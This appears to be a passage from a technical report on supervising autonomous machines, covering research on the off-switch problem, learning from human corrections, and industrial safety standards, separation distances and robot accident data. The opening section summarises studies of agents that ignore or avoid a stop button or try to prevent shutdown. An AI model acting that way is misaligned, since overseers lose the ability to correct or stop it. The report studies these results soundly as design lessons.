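*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has swapped a plus and a minus in a robot's reward function. In half of the cases with this error, the robot takes an action worth −50, whatever the supervisor orders. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the robot can gain when it works properly. A stop button does not help if the robot uses its faulty calculation to decide whether to obey it. If the robot has to obey the button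 regardless of what it calculates, the average result rises to 0.9, but this requirement fails if the robot can avoid the situations where the button works.

Carey's argument supports the existing practice in industrial machines, where the two contactors in an emergency stop cut the power regardless of what the planning software has calculated. Engineers can test this small circuit far more thoroughly than a robot's model of human preferences.

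Each side may also know something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that deletes files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
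|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the program on the new system and block it on the old one, for an average of 1. Even though the user is perfectly rational, the pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs programs for the old system at once and asks only about the others. If the assistant could report which program it has, the user could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which limited communication, or a better-informed human, made it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

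This example is relevant to remote supervision because a truck's sensors detect things that its controller cannot see, and the controller has information about blasting plans that the truck lacks. A controller who receives only a request to proceed is like the user who has not been told which program is waiting.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates that the robot's uncertainty must still be well calibrated and that the robot must model the supervisor's decisions as reasonably rational. Other researchers have looked for a solution that needs neither condition. Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents with some apparently harmless kinds of preferences will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs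 of equal length. Under certain further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely someone is to stop it early, so it gains nothing by preventing the stop.

These results all concern mathematical models. Neth notes that nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to the decision rules the models assume, so the results are more useful for showing designers what to avoid than for predicting how a particular truck will behave.

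### Corrections as training data

A stop order gives a learning machine little information about what it should have done instead. If the supervisor briefly takes the controls, the machine gets an example to copy. A machine that only imitates people has no reward to lose, so it has no incentive to avoid corrections.

In the simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, a program learns to copy recordings of human driving. A small error can take the car somewhere the recordings do not cover, such as close to the verge. The program is then more likely to make another error, and the car drifts further away. A method called DAgger addresses this by letting the learner control the car some of the time while an expert supplies the correct actions. However, experts steer less well when the car responds to only some of their movements.

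Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the expert full control during each correction:

1. The learner drives while the expert watches.
2. When the car looks unsafe, the expert takes over and drives it back to a safe position.
3. The expert returns control to the learner.
4. The program adds only the expert's recovery to its training data, and the learner trains again.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. After training on equal amounts of data, behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The behavioural cloning and DAgger programs each drove only about a kilometre, and the researchers rightly treat the result as a reason for further tests rather than as proof.

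The researchers also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. They recorded how much the learner's several neural networks disagreed each time the expert took over, and set the threshold at the average disagreement in the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained learner collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as in those where it was below.

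HG-DAgger depends on an expert who watches continuously and can react quickly, which people find hard to do for long. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot request corrections instead, when a situation is unfamiliar or the robot is likely to fail. The user sets a budget for how often it may do so. They measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of takeovers × (switching time + length of each correction).

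If switching takes ten seconds per correction, a supervisor needs 300 seconds to make 20 corrections of five seconds each. Five corrections of 20 seconds each provide just as much training data in 150 seconds. ThriftyDAgger therefore sets a stricter standard for returning control to the robot than for letting the robot keep it, which makes corrections longer and less frequent. Ten people tested it with three simulated robots while also doing a concentration task. The robots performed 80 per cent better than with the next best method, and the people did 58 per cent better on the concentration task.

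In both methods, a person corrects the machine by briefly piloting it, so a supervisor who can give only limited orders could not provide these corrections. A company that wants this kind of training data needs staff who can pilot the machine and a connection fast enough for them to do it safely.

### Return on human effort

When a whole fleet runs the same software, one correction can improve every machine. This changes which machine a person should help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide a few people among many robots and proposed a measure called return on human effort:

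return = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping).

The table applies it to an invented fleet of 100 robots with five people, measuring their time in minutes.

| Strategy | Total reward | Time spent helping | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help robots at random | 6,000 | 299 | 1.0 |
| Help where it is most useful | 6,600 | 219 | 1.5 |
| Hardly help at all | 1,000 | 9 | 5.0 |

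The measure correctly ranks the second strategy above the first, but it gives the highest score to a fleet that gets very little done. It also counts accidents only as far as they reduce the reward. A company should therefore read it alongside total output and the number of accidents.

Fleet-DAgger gives each robot a priority score and sends available staff to the robots with the highest scores. In Hoque and colleagues' version, people first reset stuck robots, then help those whose software is most uncertain, and then those most likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, people leave stuck robots idle and pilot others, because the fleet learns nothing from a reset and the robot's software would soon get it stuck again.

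In tests with 100 simulated robots, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods it was compared with. The researchers also tested it on four real robot arms pushing blocks, with two people piloting over the internet. Leaving stuck robots idle is reasonable for robots of this kind, but not for a taxi that is blocking an ambulance.

### Learning from imperfect corrections

Copying corrections can also teach a robot people's mistakes, and many of the corrections in Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiment were no better than the robot's own actions. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections more selectively. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A second program learns how a person would probably correct each proposed movement, and how consistent people's corrections are in each direction. When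 a robot inserts a plug, for example, people might always correct its sideways position the same way but push at different speeds. The robot then has to keep its sideways position close to the human correction, but can use reinforcement learning to find a better speed.

BEE reached an average success rate of 91.2 per cent, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 per cent for two other reinforcement-learning methods. It also needed the fewest human interventions on all three real-world tasks. These large differences suggest that robots can learn to do better than the people who correct them. However, consistent corrections can still be wrong. If every operator pushes the plug in at the same wrong angle, the method will hold the robot close to that angle.

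## Keeping people out of the machine's working area

A machine that learns from its supervisor's corrections still makes mistakes, and so does the supervisor. People nearby need protection that works even when both are wrong. A restricted working area can provide it, whether the boundary is a steel fence, a row of light beams or a line on a digital map.

### Where the machine can go and where people can't

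In its technical manual, OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, distinguishes several spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everywhere the robot, its tool and the part it holds could reach. The restricted space is smaller, because limiting devices stop the robot from moving beyond it. The safeguarded space surrounds the hazard, and guards or sensors protect anyone who tries to enter it. A restricted working area limits people rather than the robot, so despite its name it is closest to the safeguarded space.

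Seen from above, an arm that can reach 2.5 metres in every direction has a maximum space of nearly 20 square metres. If steel stops on the base limit its rotation to 120 degrees, the restricted space is about 6.5 square metres. The fence has to enclose all of the restricted space, even if the task uses only a narrow strip between a conveyor and a pallet, because a programming error could send the arm anywhere the stops allow. If people can walk or reach in, the safeguarded space must be larger than the restricted space, since the arm needs time to stop.

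Software can set the same limits, and they are easier to change than steel ones. However, an arm that reaches a software limit at full speed travels past it while braking, so the designer has to set the limit short of the fence. Software limits matter even more for mobile machines. A haul truck can drive as far as its fuel allows, and often only its map and positioning system keep it in its area.

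### How a factory cell protects people

Most of a cell's boundary consists of fixed guards, which are panels that workers can remove only with tools. People enter through a gate with an interlock. If the interlock only stops the arm when someone opens the gate, the gate has to be far enough away that the arm stops before the person reaches it. An arm that takes 1.5 seconds to stop needs a gate at least 2.4 metres away, because a person walks that far in that time. In a smaller cell, the designer can add guard locking, which keeps the gate shut until the arm has stopped. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an interlock with guard locking on the landing doors of lifting machines if people could fall into the shaft.

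Gates are inconvenient where workers load parts every minute, so designers often put a light curtain across the opening. A laser scanner covers an area of floor instead, and can also detect someone standing still inside it. A pressure-sensitive mat does the same by weight. Chains, signs and flashing lights make people aware of the boundary, but OSHA treats them only as additions to other safeguards.

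A light curtain no longer detects a person who has walked all the way through it. ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards, calls this "whole body access" and requires additional measures to prevent a restart while someone is inside. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also covers the distance between the safeguarded space and controls such as the reset button. If the button were too close, a worker inside the cell could reach out, press it and restart the robot next to them.

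OSHA describes an accident in which a worker entered the restricted space of a robot that was running automatically, and the back of the robot's arm pinned the worker against a post. One possible cause was a gap in the perimeter guarding that let the worker in without triggering a protective stop. The post, described in the accident report as a "safety pole", had created a place where the arm could crush someone. In another case, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector caused the sensor to signal the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

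### How far away the boundary has to be

A light curtain protects people only if the machine stops before they reach it. The long-standing formula for the separation distance is

S = K × T + C.

Here *K* is a person's approach speed, *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe, and *C* allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before a beam detects it. For a curtain that detects objects at least *d* millimetres wide, *C* is 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres.

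Suppose a robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop and the curtain detects objects of 30 millimetres. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety devices, gives two values for *K*: 2,000 millimetres per second for a moving hand and 1,600 for a walking person. The designer starts with the hand:

2,000 × 0.5 + 128 = 1,128 mm.

Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may use walking speed instead, as long as the result does not fall below 500:

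1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm.

The curtain therefore has to be at least 928 millimetres from the nearest point the robot can reach. Every additional tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 millimetres. If worn brakes increase the stopping time to 0.7 seconds, a curtain at the original distance is 320 millimetres too close, but it will still appear to work. Pilz recommends using the longest of ten measured stopping times, and OSHA advises employers to keep checking the stopping time after installation.

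The third edition of ISO 13855 replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. Its formula is

S = K × T + D + Z,

where *D* is the greatest distance a body part can get over, under or through the detection zone before triggering it. *Z* covers such things as measurement errors and brakes that lose force. If *Z* is zero and nobody can reach farther over or under the curtain than through it, the result in the example is still 928 millimetres.

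The difference is greater for cameras and three-dimensional scanners. *3D detection zone* (2026), by the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), calculates three distances for a sensor above a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to stop. Each distance includes 50 millimetres for uncertainty about the person's position, plus the size of the smallest object the sensor can detect.

| Smallest detectable object | What may get through first | Reaching distance | Separation distance |
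|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | Hand and forearm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | Outstretched arm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | Outstretched arm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

A sensor that can detect an upper arm needs almost half a metre less floor than one that cannot. Reducing the detection size from 200 to 70 millimetres saves only 13 centimetres, because a whole arm can still get through.

ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells, still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, even though ISO (2025) published the robot standard after the new edition of ISO 13855. When a reference is dated, ISO's rule is that only the cited edition applies. A standard for a particular kind of machine also takes precedence over a general one. The choice of edition makes little difference for an ordinary light curtain, but designers who use cameras should add the new edition's allowances anyway, since the 2010 edition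 did not describe them.

Both editions of ISO 13855 apply only to people aged 14 and over and exclude running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover the 928 millimetres in less than a quarter of a second, about half the time the robot needs to stop.

### Tests with people at the boundary

The German insurers' research institute tested whether people could crawl under a detection zone. Such zones usually begin above the floor, because measurement errors could otherwise cause the floor to trigger the sensor. Forty-three pupils aged at least 14 took part, since they are the smallest people the standard is meant to protect. When the zone began 300 millimetres above the floor, 41 of the 43 got underneath. At 250 millimetres, 30 of 41 did, and at 200 millimetres only one did.

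The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed a gap of 300 millimetres. The new edition limits the gap to 200 millimetres for devices that only detect whole-body access, and allows 300 only if a risk assessment shows it is sufficient. The results strongly support this change. Using a higher approach speed in the formula would not have helped, because a machine doesn't begin to stop for a person unless its sensor detects them.

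In an earlier study, 20 people assembled parts at a real turntable next to a virtual robot. An invisible detection zone, either a sphere or a box, surrounded the robot. People entered the sphere less often than the box, probably because it was smaller and had no corners. They also entered the detection zone less often when a warning zone surrounded it. A line on the floor did not help them judge where the detection zone was at arm height. Some participants kept well clear of the detection zone, while others entered it far more often.

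DGUV concludes that the study confirms the standard walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second. But the study tested twenty people doing calm assembly work with no real danger, so it can confirm that speed only for that kind of work. Both studies examine how people move around a detection zone. Neither measures how often a sensor misses someone inside it, for example in dust or bright sunlight.

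### Enclosed zones and on-board detection

A fence around a fixed robot can stay where it is, but a mobile machine may work in a different place each week. The Machinery Regulation therefore gives the manufacturer of an autonomous mobile machine a choice in section 3.3.3 of its Annex III. The machine must meet at least one of these conditions, and both if the risk assessment shows that this is necessary:

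- it moves and works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge
- it has devices that detect any person, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk.

The enclosed zone does not need a solid fence all the way round, because protective devices such as light curtains can close the openings. A driverless forklift in a locked high-bay store could meet the first condition and run without detecting people. In an aisle that it shares with order pickers, it would have to detect them, including someone kneeling behind a pallet. It makes sense to apply both conditions to a heavy machine in a zone that people often enter, because a fence does not protect a person who is already inside.

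An enclosure is simpler to check than a detector. An inspector can walk round it and test each gate, whereas nobody can test a camera with every posture, coat and kind of weather. The manufacturer has to comply with the rule, but the customer usually builds the enclosure. The regulation partly deals with this by requiring the instructions to describe the machine's intended travel, working areas and danger zones. If the customer later takes down a wall to make room for another production line, people near a machine without on-board detection lose their only protection.

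On-board detection also helps when the machine travels outside the enclosure. The regulation specifically requires designers to prevent collisions with people while a machine drives itself to its charging station. But section 3.3.3 sets no minimum range or detection rate, so manufacturers have to work these out from the machine's speed and braking.

### Working without a fence

Fixed robots can also work without fences. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 took over most of the requirements for sharing a workspace from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a "robot cell" under this standard may have scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be suitable for sharing a workspace. For example, a light, slow arm is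 dangerous if it is carrying a red-hot bolt.

Speed and separation monitoring can replace a fence. The robot slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it. The required distance has to include how far the robot moves towards the person while it brakes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the distance at the moment of detection is therefore not a safe measure by itself.

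For a robot moving at speed *v* towards a person who approaches at speed *h*, the separation distance is

S = h(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + C,

where *t* is the reaction time, *a* is the braking rate and *C* covers reaching and measurement errors. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with a person at 1.6 metres per second, a robot at 1.0 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2.0 metres per second squared and allowances of 0.33 metres. The robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop, during which the person walks 1.12 metres. The robot itself moves 0.20 metres before it brakes and 0.25 metres while braking. With the allowances, the total is 1.90 metres.

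*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the same relation in reverse, as the highest speed allowed at a given distance:

v = √(h² + (at)² + 2a(S − C)) − at − h.

The table applies it to the same robot and person.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.66 m/s |
| 1.9 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.32 m/s |
| 0.65 m | 0 |

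*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. Between the two boundaries, the robot's speed falls linearly as a person approaches, and the robot stops when someone enters the inner field. Speeds on a straight line between two safe points in the table above are always slightly lower than the formula allows, so the simplification reduces production a little without reducing safety.

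The same paper proposes tracking where people walk and adjusting the fields to fit, which could save floor space and avoid unnecessary slowdowns. But recorded movements show where people usually go, and the fields must also protect a visitor who takes an unusual route. The recorded positions should therefore never be used to reduce the calculated distance.

The calculation also depends on values that change as the robot wears, warms up or carries heavier parts. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a robot that appears to have 10 centimetres to spare at a distance of 2.0 metres, but is 86 centimetres too close under the day's conditions. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.2 metres per second squared would be enough to cause this shortfall.

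Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. For a brief impact, a simple model treats the body as a spring of stiffness *k*. If *F* is the greatest permissible force, and the moving masses of the robot and the body part are *m* and *M*, the highest permissible speed is

v = (F / √k) × √(1/m + 1/M).

If the chest has a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a robot with a moving mass of 20 kilograms may travel at up to about 0.48 metres per second, and one with a moving mass of 5 kilograms at up to about 0.84. The formula assumes that the body can move away. Different limits apply if the arm presses someone against a table, and a sharp tool can cut at forces far below these limits. OSHA says that contact with the face, temples and throat must be prevented altogether.

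Monitoring separation suits fast robots with plenty of space around them, while limiting force suits light robots at a shared bench. Many applications combine the two methods, so that the robot works fast when nobody is near and slows to a harmless speed when someone approaches. With either method, people's safety depends on the robot's speed, so OSHA advises having a safety function monitor it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 define safety functions of this kind in more detail than the 2011 editions. The separation formula is now in a mandatory annex of ISO 10218-2, but the numerical limits for contact are in an annex that only gives guidance.

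### Humanoid robots outside fences

Both methods assume that a robot can slow or stop without becoming more dangerous, but a humanoid may fall when it does. The standard for balancing robots is still a draft. Humanoids are not prohibited from working among people without a fence in the meantime, but each manufacturer has to justify its own risk assessment.

The Siemens test cell, where a humanoid moved cubes behind a light curtain, shows how hard this is. Ding and colleagues used a single boundary and left speed and separation monitoring for later work. Even with a single boundary, the usual formula was not enough, because the robot could walk towards the curtain while a person walked through it. If the robot moved at 0.5 metres per second, the two would approach each other at 2.1 metres per second and close a gap of about 2.3 metres during the worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds. The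 cell measured 3 by 1.5 metres.

This slightly overstates the distance, since the robot slows before it stops, but it makes no allowance for an outstretched arm or a fall. Ding and colleagues limited the robot's speed and where it could walk, and they describe their separation distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified value. Until robots can stop reliably in mid-step, a fence with a generous margin is much safer.

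### Keeping machines out of places where people work

Some people have to work inside a machine's working area. A crew resurfacing a motorway, for example, has to stand where cars normally drive. The boundary then has to surround the people and keep the machines out. Human drivers recognise cones and signs as a boundary, even though they could easily drive through them. A driverless car has to recognise them too, or receive a map update showing the closure.

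In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 driverless taxis after at least 13 cases in which its cars drove into closed highway work zones. According to KGO-TV's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), six cases happened in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. The company attributed them to a software problem and was still developing a fix. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many work zones the cars avoided.

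Waymo responded immediately by restricting freeway driving, while its cars continued to operate on surface streets. Like the steel stops on a robot arm, this reduced the space the machine may enter. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway work zone, even if its software misinterprets cones.

High speed makes these closures especially dangerous. A car at 100 kilometres per hour that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop. If it recognises the closure only at the first cones, it will be well inside the closed area before it stops.

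Maps can provide earlier warning, but they tend to fail unsafely. A robot stops when its light curtain loses power, whereas a car drives on as if the lane were open when a closure is missing from its map. An operator could reverse this default by allowing cars onto a stretch of freeway only if the road authority had recently confirmed that it was open. This would interrupt the service whenever the authority's data was late, which seems acceptable where people are working on foot beside fast traffic. Positioning errors matter as well, since a car that places itself three metres too far to the left also misplaces the edge of the closed lane by three metres.

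### What a boundary changes for the supervisor

A boundary gives the supervisor a clear event to notice, such as an open gate, rather than something that may be as subtle as a person walking slightly too close to a moving truck. A gate switch also produces far fewer false alarms than software that detects people in camera images, so the supervisor has more reason to trust its alarms.

A boundary can also give the supervisor more time, although the distances quickly become impractical. In the earlier example, a haul truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour took about ten seconds and 81 metres to stop, including the 4.5-second delay in the remote order. A person walks 16 metres in that time, so if the supervisor's order were the only protection, the boundary would have to be at least 97 metres from the truck. An on-board system that reacts in half a second would reduce this to 46 metres.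 A mine may have that much space, but a warehouse does not, so the protective stop in a warehouse has to be automatic.

The supervisor's most dangerous decision is often whether to restart a machine. Suppose a gate opens, a driverless forklift stops, and the gate closes again a minute later. Whoever opened the gate may have looked in and left, or may be standing behind a rack. A camera may satisfy the regulation's visibility rule without showing what is behind the rack. If a zone has hidden corners, a worker should have to search it and press a reset button on site before the supervisor can restart anything.

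Boundaries can also make supervisors less careful. A supervisor who has never found anyone inside the fence may start ordering restarts without looking at the picture, much as Uber's test operator stopped watching the road.

### When two layers of protection are independent

Designers often combine a boundary with on-board detection or a supervisor, so that one layer protects people if the other fails. Suppose each layer fails in one dangerous situation in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together in one situation in 10,000. Safety engineers allow for shared causes with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both layers at once. With a failure probability *p* for each layer, the probability that both fail is roughly

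βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Ding and colleagues cite 0.1 as a conservative value for the share of failures that redundant parts of a safety system have in common. With that value, both layers fail in about one situation in 925, more than ten times as often as you would get by simply multiplying their failure rates. Nearly all of these double failures have a shared cause, so removing shared causes helps more than making each layer somewhat better.

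The shared part is not always obvious. The humanoid in the Siemens cell also carried a laser sensor that could stop it for nearby obstacles. The team left this sensor out of its safety case, partly because nobody had established that it was independent. The sensor and the light curtain detect people in different ways and from different places, but both rely on the robot's own computer to carry out the stop and on the same balancing software to keep the robot upright. If that software fails, neither can stop the robot safely.

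A supervisor is often less independent of the machine's protective devices than the staffing plan implies. If a gate switch sticks in the closed position, the machine keeps running when someone opens the gate, and the supervisor's screen still shows the gate as closed. A camera with its own power supply and network connection would give the supervisor a separate source of information, if someone watches it. The European rule that blocks a supervisor's orders when protective devices are not working helps prevent careless restarts, but it makes the supervisor more dependent on those devices.

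A later decision can also make one layer of protection depend on another. A company might fit both a fence and on-board detection, then reduce the detector's range inside the fence because false stops are slowing production. The company accepted the shorter range because the fence was there, so anyone who gets past the fence has much less protection than the original design intended.

Designers can look for such connections by listing single events and checking which layers each one disables. A power cut should stop the machine, whichever layers it disables. Heavy dust may block the view of both a camera and a laser scanner but leaves a fence intact. A faulty software update could disable both the on-board detector and the supervisor's alerts, but a gate switch wired directly to the motor's power supply would still work.

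## People who must enter the working area

Even when a machine is fenced off, people must sometimes enter its working area. They clear jammed parts, clean sensors and replace worn bearings, and a technician teaching a robot arm a new weld may have to stand close enough to see the tip of the tool. In a mine that uses autonomous trucks, people grade and water the roads, refuel the trucks and retrieve the ones that break down.

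People who must enter the working area often face more danger than anyone outside the fence. They work within reach of a machine that may already be malfunctioning, and they are concentrating on the fault. The fence gives them little protection because they cross it on purpose. After a fatal accident in which a robot pinned a worker against a post, the US public health agency CDC (1985) concluded that the barrier around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry.

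The best protection is to remove the reason for going in. Engineers can move grease points outside the fence, install a camera to observe an intermittent fault, or redesign a feeder that keeps jamming. For jobs that still require entry, the worker needs a way to make sure the machine cannot move.

### Entering a factory cell

Suppose a robot that stacks boxes has dropped one behind its base. A careful entry goes like this:

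1. The worker presses a request button at the gate, which stays locked for the moment.
2. The control system brings the arm to a controlled stop, preferably low down and with an empty gripper, so that no load hangs over the worker.
3. Once the safety system has confirmed that the arm is at a standstill, it unlocks the gate. Opening the gate triggers the interlock, which blocks automatic operation.
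4. Before stepping inside, the worker switches off the electricity and the compressed air and fastens each switch or valve in the off position with a personal padlock. Nobody else has the key. A tag shows whose lock it is.
5. The worker releases any stored energy, for instance by venting the air lines and propping up an arm that could sag, and then presses the start button to test that nothing happens.
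6. After the job, the worker checks that every person and tool is out of the cell, closes the gate and removes the padlocks.
7. From a place outside with a view of the whole cell, the worker resets the safety system and then gives a separate order to start.

Isolation follows the same pattern in other industries. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) tells maintenance workers to identify and isolate every energy source, attach a padlock and a tag, release any stored energy, and test the isolation. For especially hazardous work, it describes a permit system in which a formal document confirms that all safety measures are in place before anyone starts.

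The padlock on the power switch prevents other people from restarting the robot while a worker is inside. Without it, a colleague might close the gate, and someone who cannot see the worker behind the robot's base, such as a remote supervisor, might then restart the robot. If four people go in, each attaches their own lock, and the power stays off until the last of them has come out.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes several deaths that official investigators examined in detail. One worker, who was pinned against a post, had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off or locking out the power. Another was on top of a robot, looking for tools left behind after maintenance, when the moulding machine automatically started its next cycle. A third was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the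 worker. The robot still had power in each of these cases.

Workers skip isolation partly because it takes so long compared with the job. If a cell jams ten times in an eight-hour shift and each full lockout takes five minutes, the cell loses about 10 per cent of its production, even though each jam takes only half a minute to clear. American law therefore lets employers use other effective protection for small, routine tasks that form part of normal production, such as a gate interlock that the worker can lock open. This is reasonable for picking up a box near the gate, but much less so when the worker has to climb behind the robot, where a colleague can't see them.

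### Working inside with the power on

Some jobs are impossible with the power off. A technician who is teaching an arm, for example, has to move it to each position.

A technician who must move a robot arm from inside its working area first turns a key switch from automatic to manual mode, which limits the tip of the arm to 250 millimetres per second. The arm then moves only while the technician holds the button for that movement and keeps an enabling device half pressed. The enabling device is a three-position switch, usually on the back of the teach pendant. Letting go of it or squeezing it hard stops the arm. Designers added the third position because a frightened person may either drop the pendant or clench it.

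The low speed gives the technician time to react. If the arm moves the wrong way and the technician takes half a second to release the switch, the tip travels 12.5 centimetres before the arm begins to stop. At 2 metres per second, it would travel a metre. A slow arm can still crush someone who has no room to step back, so a pole or cabinet close to the robot is dangerous during this work.

An enabling device protects only the person who holds it. A second technician who goes in to watch needs their own, connected so that either person can stop the robot. While the robot is in manual mode, controls outside the cell, including a remote supervisor's, must not be able to start it.

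The hardest case is a fault that appears only at full speed in automatic mode. A technician may be tempted to watch it from inside the working area, but it is safer to film it or watch through the fence, and then go in with the arm stopped.

### Deaths and injuries around robots

Layne searched the US government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read the description of each case, and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Of these deaths, 34 involved fixed robots and seven involved mobile robots. In 32 cases the robot struck or pressed the person while moving under its own power.

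At least 24 of the 41 people, or 58.5 per cent, died during maintenance of the robot. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths include the type of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are mostly short jobs that interrupt production, and a full lockout seems least worth the trouble for such jobs.

Maintenance probably accounts for a larger share of the deaths than the descriptions show. They mention it in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 but in 16 of the 22 after that. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, but the descriptions also became more detailed. They give the type of robot in about half of the earlier cases and nine-tenths of the later ones. The later figure of 73 per cent is therefore likely to be closer to the truth for the whole period.

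The robot industry has long drawn the same conclusion. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, Patrick Davison, the association's director of standards development, says that serious injuries during production are "very unlikely" and that most accidents happen during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting. Layne's figures support his claim about most accidents better than his claim about production, because up to 17 of the 41 deaths may have happened during ordinary production.

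*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), by Sanders, Şener and Chen, examines 77 nonfatal robot accidents that employers reported to OSHA as severe between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, since a device that detects only a whole body would not prevent many of these injuries.

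The largest set of records comes from insurance. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Many claims had little to do with a robot's moving arm. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts onto a robot's fixture, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips.

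The researchers classify three-quarters of the claims as involving "collaborative" applications, but this category probably includes many conventional robots. It covers ordinary tasks such as welding and handling materials, and the light arms now sold for working beside people were rare in the early 2000s, when many of the injuries happened.

### How many happened inside a guarded area

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues can give a firm share for guarded areas, because most of the descriptions leave it out.

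| | Yes | No | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne: death during maintenance | 24 | – | 17 |
| Layne: cell, cage or light curtain mentioned | 10 | – | 31 |
| Suresh and colleagues: robot in a cage | 150 | 336 | 590 |
| Suresh and colleagues: robot powered | 522 | 202 | 352 |

The share of Ohio claims involving a caged robot could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 69 per cent. In Layne's study, the share is at least 24 per cent if a mention of a cell means that the person was inside it, but the person may have been outside.

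Even with complete descriptions, researchers could not tell how dangerous maintenance is without knowing how many hours people spend on it. Maintenance accounts for 58.5 per cent of the deaths. If it made up 5 per cent of the time people spend near robots, an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it made up 60 per cent, because production workers stay outside the fence, an hour of maintenance would be slightly safer than an hour of other work. The first assumption may well be nearer the truth in many factories, but nobody has measured the share nationally.

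The same gap makes it impossible to judge from these records how well cages work. Among the Ohio claims with a clear description, uncaged robots outnumber caged ones by more than two to one. On average, a caged robot would have produced about one-ninth as many claims as an uncaged one if cages surrounded 80 per cent of the state's robots, but nearly twice as many if they surrounded only 20 per cent.

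Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. American deaths stayed between seven and nine in each five-year period from 1998, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so deaths per robot have probably fallen. Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they could not calculate rates, the data exclude most very large employers because they insure themselves, and the final year was 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories.

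The death counts depend on what the researchers classify as a robot. EHS Today reported that NIOSH, the US research institute where Layne works, had identified at least 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015. Layne's later study covers two more years but counts 20 fewer deaths. Layne believes even this count is too low, because a keyword search misses cases whose descriptions use other words. Official injury codes had no separate category for robots. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* argues that a standard classification would make such cases easier to find.

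### Autonomous zones in mines

A factory can stop one robot to let one person in, but a mine would lose far too much production if it stopped 40 trucks whenever a grader had to smooth a road. People therefore enter the trucks' area while the trucks keep running.

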